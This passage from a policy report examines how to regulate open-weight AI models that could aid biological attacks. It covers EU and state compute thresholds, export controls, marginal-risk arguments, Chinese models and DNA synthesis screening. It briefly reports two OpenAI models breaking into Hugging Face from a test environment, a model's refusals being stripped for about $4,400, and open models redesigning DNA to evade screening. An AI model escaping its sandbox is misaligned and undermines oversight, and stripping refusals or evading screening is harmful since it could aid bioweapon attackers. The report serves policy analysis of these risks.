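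The Attorney General's power would have resembled a delegated act more than a designation. The office could have changed a general definition without a new statute, but it could not have singled out one model. Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which do not bind the Legislature, replaced this power.

New York's office has broader rulemaking powers. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, authorises an office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations that implement the law and to consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. But the statute fixes the 10^26 threshold and applies only to frontier models, so a regulation could not extend it to a model below the threshold.

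The office could perhaps require large frontier developers to report which smaller models they had distilled from a frontier model, on the theory that this is information about how they use the frontier model. A court might reject even that requirement. If a court upheld it, New York would learn that the small models existed but could not require anyone to test them.

### The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic

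On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. The executive order on advanced AI signed that month disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner's October article on the administration's testing regime calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

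No AI statute authorized the Commerce Department to designate models. It used an older power for a similar purpose, and the effect on Anthropic was much like a designation with an immediate ban. The episode shows that a government can act very quickly against a named developer when it already has the authority to issue a binding order. Under the EU's procedure, more than 19 days could easily pass before the Commission began its assessment.

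Much of that speed came from weak procedural protection. US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public-notice requirements and from ordinary court review. A developer facing such an order therefore has a strong reason to negotiate, even if the government is wrong. The administration had not published its testing framework, so other companies could not easily tell what might lead to another order. The AI Act's criteria are vague but public, and a developer can challenge a decision based on them.

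The action is also a poor guide to how designation would work for open-weight models. Anthropic could withdraw its models because they ran on servers it controlled. Export controls generally do not cover software that its developer has already published, so a government seeking the same result with an open-weight model would have to act before publication.

### Staff, evidence and foreign developers

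Designation suits a small office because it uses staff time only on models that somebody has reason to suspect, whereas a lower compute threshold would bring in every model above it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the AI Office had only about 40 people in its AI safety unit and was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Those staff also have to supervise the companies above the threshold, so a few contested designations a year could take up much of their time. New York's office would have less trouble paying for the work, because it charges its running costs to the large frontier developers.

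A regulator can designate something more easily when the criterion is a count. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, as Uuk mentions, but that law sets a fixed threshold of monthly users in the EU. To designate a model for its biological capability, the Commission would have to explain why particular test scores amount to a systemic risk, and the laboratory trials have not settled how far such scores translate into uplift.

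The European Commission has good access to evidence once it opens an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand a model's weights and source code and to make the developer stop logging what the testers do. The Commission can also appoint scientific panel members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure.

Learning which models to evaluate is harder. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. He said the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. For a small open-weight model, published test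 results would probably be the Commission's main source of information. This gives developers an incentive not to run biology tests, because reporting high scores would give the Commission its evidence.

The European Commission's emergency powers are little help with a model it has not designated. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health. But it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The developer of an open-source model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has no duty to assess biological risk, so publishing a dangerous model might not break any rule.

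An open-source developer outside the EU needs no representative there until its model is classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission might therefore have nobody in Europe to deal with while it gathers evidence. Designation would require the developer to appoint a representative. If the developer ignored this duty, the Commission could impose a fine but might struggle to collect it.

Designation also carries a political risk that a threshold does not, because a decision naming one American or Chinese company looks like a judgement about that company, even if the evidence is sound. According to the report that Uuk summarises, EU leaders are undecided about stepping up regulation, partly because of the economic and geopolitical downsides. Since the Commission never has to use its power to designate, it can easily put off doing so in those conditions.

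### Before and after publication

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model on 1 March. Outside testers report worrying biology scores at the end of the month, and the panel agrees on an alert at the end of April. The AI Office spends two weeks considering the alert and two months evaluating the model. The Commission then gives the developer three weeks to comment and takes a few more weeks to write its decision. The designation would arrive in late August, nearly six months after publication. These durations are guesses, but none is slow for a public authority.

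If a regulator designated a model after its weights had been released, the duty to protect those weights from theft would be pointless, and new safeguards would reach only people who had not yet downloaded the model. The developer could still test the model properly and share the results, which might help laboratories and DNA suppliers prepare. Designation would have more effect on the developer's later releases. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the duties would probably extend to new versions built on the same weights, but a successor trained from scratch might need a new designation.

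Designating a model before publication could prevent the harm, but the Commission would seldom be able to do it, because developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP do not have to announce that the models exist. The legal position would also be uncertain, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk notes. Early designation would be most likely if a whistleblower reported the model, or if the developer's previous model had already caused concern.

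Requiring advance notice would make early designation more realistic. A legislature could require anyone planning to publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP to tell the regulator 30 days ahead and provide a copy for testing. The regulator could quickly test the model on a set of biology questions. If the results were worrying, it could postpone publication for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while it completed a full assessment and heard the developer's objections. The postponement would lapse if the regulator missed the deadline.

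This scheme would have some of the speed of the Commerce Department's action while giving the developer published criteria and an end date for the restriction. A mistaken postponement would delay an honest developer by two months, a serious but recoverable loss for a small company in a fast-moving market. The regulator could not undo a mistaken publication. The scheme would still depend on developers giving notice, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could upload the weights first.

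## Whether wider coverage is worth its costs

A new rule might do more harm than good, even if it covers models that fall outside all three laws and score well on biology tests. Every developer it covers would bear its costs, and most of them will have built something harmless. The rule would prevent an attack only if it denied a would-be attacker help they could not get elsewhere. People who would leave the compute gap open doubt that this would happen often.

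### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known version of this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that policy should respond to marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what closed models and older tools such as web search already pose. Withholding a model does not protect anyone from an attacker who could have found the same instructions with a search engine.

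*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds. A researcher specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The researcher then gives evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues examined studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that most had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They did not conclude that the biological risk was low, and they accepted that a developer cannot take back released weights.

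In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technologies and from open models already released. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor open models, partly by measuring how quickly they matched closed ones.

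NTIA's advice relied on a finding that no model at the time, open or closed, helped more with weapons tasks than the internet did. Trials have since measured large gains for novices on computer-based work, so the finding is out of date for that kind of work. Laboratory trials have not settled whether it still holds for physical work, so anyone who wants proof of real-world uplift before regulating can still say it is missing.

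Small increases in risk can also add up when developers compare each release only with existing open models, as Meta and Reflection AI did. If each of ten successive models raised the chance of an attack by 5% over the previous one, the ten together would raise it by 63%. NTIA recognized part of this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also acknowledged that evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after its release, when a restriction would do little.

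### What openness is worth

Open weights have benefits, some of which bear directly on safety. Kapoor and colleagues point out that several kinds of research on a model's security and inner workings require its weights. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later on an open model, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Because many firms can adapt the same model, open weights make it harder for a few companies to control the market.

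Biologists have another reason to want open models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports from interviews that safeguards on closed models often block legitimate research. Someone developing a vaccine may ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threats. A rule that led developers to strip virology from every open model would also hinder some efforts to use AI for biosecurity.

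How much a rule would reduce the benefits of open release depends on what it requires. Requiring developers to test a model and report the results leaves the weights available to everyone. A rule that delays publication reduces the benefits more, and one that leads developers to keep their weights private removes most of them.

Wider coverage would also conflict with US policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to encourage open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Supporters of this policy worry that new duties would burden American developers and drive their users to Chinese models. That shift could weaken safeguards, since the three open models that refused the most dangerous prompts in Reflection AI's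 tests were all American.

### A short warning and no recall

Steven Adler, who formerly led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, thinks governments have less time than the cautious approach assumes. He wrote *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) just after Anthropic announced that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 significantly helping people with basic training to make bioweapons. In January 2025, DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI previewed it. Adler expected other developers to match Claude Opus 4 in much the same way, and some of them to publish the weights.

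NTIA had hoped to use leading closed models as an early warning. A few months' warning is enough time to run tests but rarely enough to pass a law, so legislators who want to use it have to set up the duties and the testing body beforehand.

Adler concedes that few people want to attack others with a pathogen, and that obtaining materials may be harder than companies assume. The article also doesn't reject compute thresholds. Adler wanted a legal duty to test, triggered by objective inputs such as compute or data, so that developers could not decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

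The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) describes how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993. The cult had plenty of money and motivation, but it used the wrong strain and a weak suspension. A capable model might have caught both mistakes. The case shows that a lack of expertise can stop an attack, but it doesn't show that an open model would supply enough of what was missing. Most of the essay's proposals for the US government apply only if tests show an unacceptable risk.

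### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to put a number on the danger. He estimated that openly releasing models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points:

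0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size would require an increase of about 0.33 points. A smaller increase would be enough if some of the pandemics were much deadlier.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The models really do help amateurs a great deal. At the time, Greenblatt thought it about 35% likely that OpenAI's o3 could do so when tested well.
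- Without the open releases, no open model would have this ability, and closed models would have good safeguards.
- At least a few slightly competent people would try. Greenblatt called the estimate very uncertain, largely because nobody knows how many such people there are.
- Defences stay roughly as they were. Better screening of DNA orders would lower the figure.

One critic objected that terrorists seldom choose the most destructive plan available. Greenblatt replied that a few attempts would be enough, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

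Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30%, and thought open models reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He was too unsure of the benefit to campaign for such releases, but he advised people mainly worried about AI takeover not to campaign against them. He still wanted developers to test for biological risk and remove virology from the training data.

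Someone who gives the takeover argument less weight would reach the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Greenblatt valued each death averted at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the yearly harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and he doubted that the other benefits of open release were that large. Another critic said that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If so, restricting only the largest models would have little effect on safety research, but a rule aimed at smaller models would cover the ones researchers use most.

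Greenblatt's values also show how much the cost of a rule matters. Screening the 100 models above the compute floor in the earlier example would cost $2 million a year, so it would have to avert between one death every five years and two deaths a year to pay for itself. It would do so even if the estimate of 100,000 is far too high, provided somebody acts on the results. A rule that cost the economy $100 billion a year by suppressing open models would have to avert 10,000 to 100,000 deaths a year to break even.

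No rule in one jurisdiction could avert all the expected deaths, because the estimate compares open release with a world in which nobody releases such a model. Suppose a covered developer would have published the first such model in January, and an uncovered developer publishes an equally capable one in July. Stopping the January release would avert half a year's expected deaths, or 50,000 on Greenblatt's figure. If the uncovered developer instead publishes in the same week, stopping the covered developer's release would avert almost none.

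### Chinese developers and the House report

Whether wider coverage is worth its costs therefore depends largely on who develops the leading open models, and many of those developers are Chinese. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks usage, were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

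In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on how American companies use Chinese AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises its case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. Anysphere built its main coding model on one from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

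These cases show that a developer may have little contact with the people who use its model. The committees note in their foreword that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that tracing the copies is much harder than finding a piece of equipment. The report also describes a test in which a model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The model's developer, Zhipu, also made GLM-5 and is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it but does not stop anyone from downloading its models.

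A lower threshold in New York or California could legally apply to a Chinese developer, because publishing weights counts as deploying a model, but collecting a penalty would be harder. Alibaba might comply to protect its US business. A smaller company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore the law.

The EU has more leverage because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, and some Chinese developers want paying European customers for their online services. But a developer could exclude the EU in its licence and leave the weights online, where an attacker could still download them and ignore the licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that built the model into a product for the EU despite the exclusion would count as the model's provider. It would be responsible for a model that someone else had trained, so it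 would probably choose another one.

### Hosting sites and companies that build on open models

Rules are easier to enforce against a hosting site than against a developer in Beijing. Hugging Face, the best-known host, is an American company based in New York. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model, not the site, as its provider, and the state laws also place their duties on developers. A legislature could require large hosts to refuse any model above a certain size or compute level unless it comes with biology test results.

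Such a duty would remove the easiest source of a dangerous model and slow its spread, but it would not remove the model from the internet. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users. Hosts would also struggle to recognise renamed and modified copies.

Companies that rent out computing power could add another check. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies dedicated to running open models know which model each customer is using, so they could do some monitoring. Monitoring works best for very large models. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so most people would have to rent hardware to run it. A 30-billion-parameter model fits on a good home computer, so the small models that raise the most doubts about compute thresholds are the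 hardest to monitor this way.

Duties on the companies that build products with open models would do even less about biological misuse. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the House report's 12 recommendations, including a standard for tracing where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Reuters reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. These measures address dependence and espionage, and would not affect someone working alone on a downloaded model.

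The report's proposal for an American open-weight programme could matter more, for better or worse. If American models displaced Chinese ones, more of the leading developers would be subject to American law. But an attacker could still choose whichever model helped most. The supply of Chinese models may also shrink without any American action. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, and Teran writes that Alibaba may be moving towards closed releases. If the supply did shrink, rules for American and European developers would cover a larger share of the problem.

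A government can also test a foreign model even if it has no power over the developer, as CAISI has done with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Hospitals and DNA suppliers would learn from rapid testing what to prepare for, though the testing could not prevent the release.

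### Rules based on the developer

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, which would regulate the leading AI companies instead of individual models above a training compute threshold. The trigger would be a test such as how much a company spends on AI research and development.

An entity-based law could close one part of the compute gap by requiring a company above the spending limit to assess every model it publishes, including those below the state compute thresholds. Meta would then have to assess Muse Glimmer regardless of its training compute, and nobody would have to decide whether the teacher model's compute counted toward the thresholds.

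Such a law is also easy to administer. A company knows roughly what it will spend in the coming year, and a regulator can check the figure against audited accounts. The law would cover only a handful of companies, all of which could afford to comply, and no universities.

A threshold based on company spending would miss capable models from small developers. A training run like the one in the earlier examples costs about $5 million, so a company could train 200 such models before spending $1 billion. Experiments and salaries would reduce that number, but an efficient company could still publish a worrying model while spending far less than any threshold that exempted ordinary start-ups. The approach also does nothing about foreign companies that ignore the law, or people who modify a model after its release.

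### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA works at a later stage and does not depend on which model an attacker used. Laboratories usually order this DNA online from companies that make it. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match and the customer has no good reason to want the DNA, it can refuse the order and alert the authorities.

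The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report flagged orders. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised. The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will verify the screening services, whereas the previous framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves.

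The policy does not bind private buyers, who are more likely to be attackers. Suppliers that serve both private buyers and buyers the policy does bind may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Congress could close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in February 2026, which would make screening mandatory for DNA suppliers, and the House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November. NTI wants a combined version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The sponsors would have to introduce it as a new bill because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

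The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also describes initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to sell to American customers.

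### How well screening would work

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) relays doubts that several experts expressed in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the new US policy on synthetic DNA but warned that an attacker could buy many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, while many older ones remain in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

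Even Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic organisation and major funder of screening, accepts some of this. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that gene-length screening is insufficient by itself because of new ways to assemble genomes from short fragments, and that many current screening methods may need improving to cope with AI agents. They aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

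Treat these goals as the chances that a randomly chosen supplier screens and that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order. The chance of catching one order is then:

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If outcomes were independent, an attacker who tried five suppliers would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one order through, but less than a 0.2% chance of getting all five through without being caught. So screening protects much better if suppliers report suspicious orders and somebody investigates them quickly. It protects less if attackers can find out which suppliers don't screen, which is why Monrad and colleagues want to keep that uncertain.

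AI models could also weaken screening by designing sequences that work like dangerous ones without resembling them. Teran reports concerns that S. 3741 might miss such sequences because it relies on comparing orders with known ones. In some of SecureBio's tests, open models can already redesign DNA fragments to evade screening. How well screening works therefore depends partly on what models can do, and testing open models could help suppliers find weaknesses before attackers do.

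### Which cases each alternative reaches

The table compares the two alternatives. "Reached" in the last column means that a screening supplier would have a chance to stop the order.

| Case | Entity-based rules | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Small model from a very large US company, such as Muse Glimmer | Reached, if the duties cover all its models | Reached |
| Efficient model from a start-up that spends $50 million a year | Missed | Reached |
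| Chinese model such as GLM-5 or Kimi K2 | Reached on paper, if the company spends enough | Reached |
| Anonymous copy with its refusals removed | Missed | Reached |
| Any model, used with a pathogen taken from nature | Depends on the developer | Missed |
| Any model, used with an older benchtop synthesiser | Depends on the developer | Missed |

Screening DNA orders covers more of these cases because even an attacker with an untraceable model may need to buy DNA. Entity-based rules act earlier and could lead a large company to fix or withhold a dangerous model before anyone downloads it. A legislature could adopt both without lowering a compute threshold. Neither would cover an attacker who uses a model from a small or foreign developer and doesn't need to order DNA.

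Some attackers would not need to order DNA from a supplier, because they could ask a model how to grow or alter live samples they already had. The Counterfactual's essay describes an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, that held thousands of vials of biological material, including potential pathogens. Partly because of this risk, Monrad and colleagues are starting a programme to secure live pathogens, contract laboratories and automated laboratories. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any outbreak, deliberate or not.
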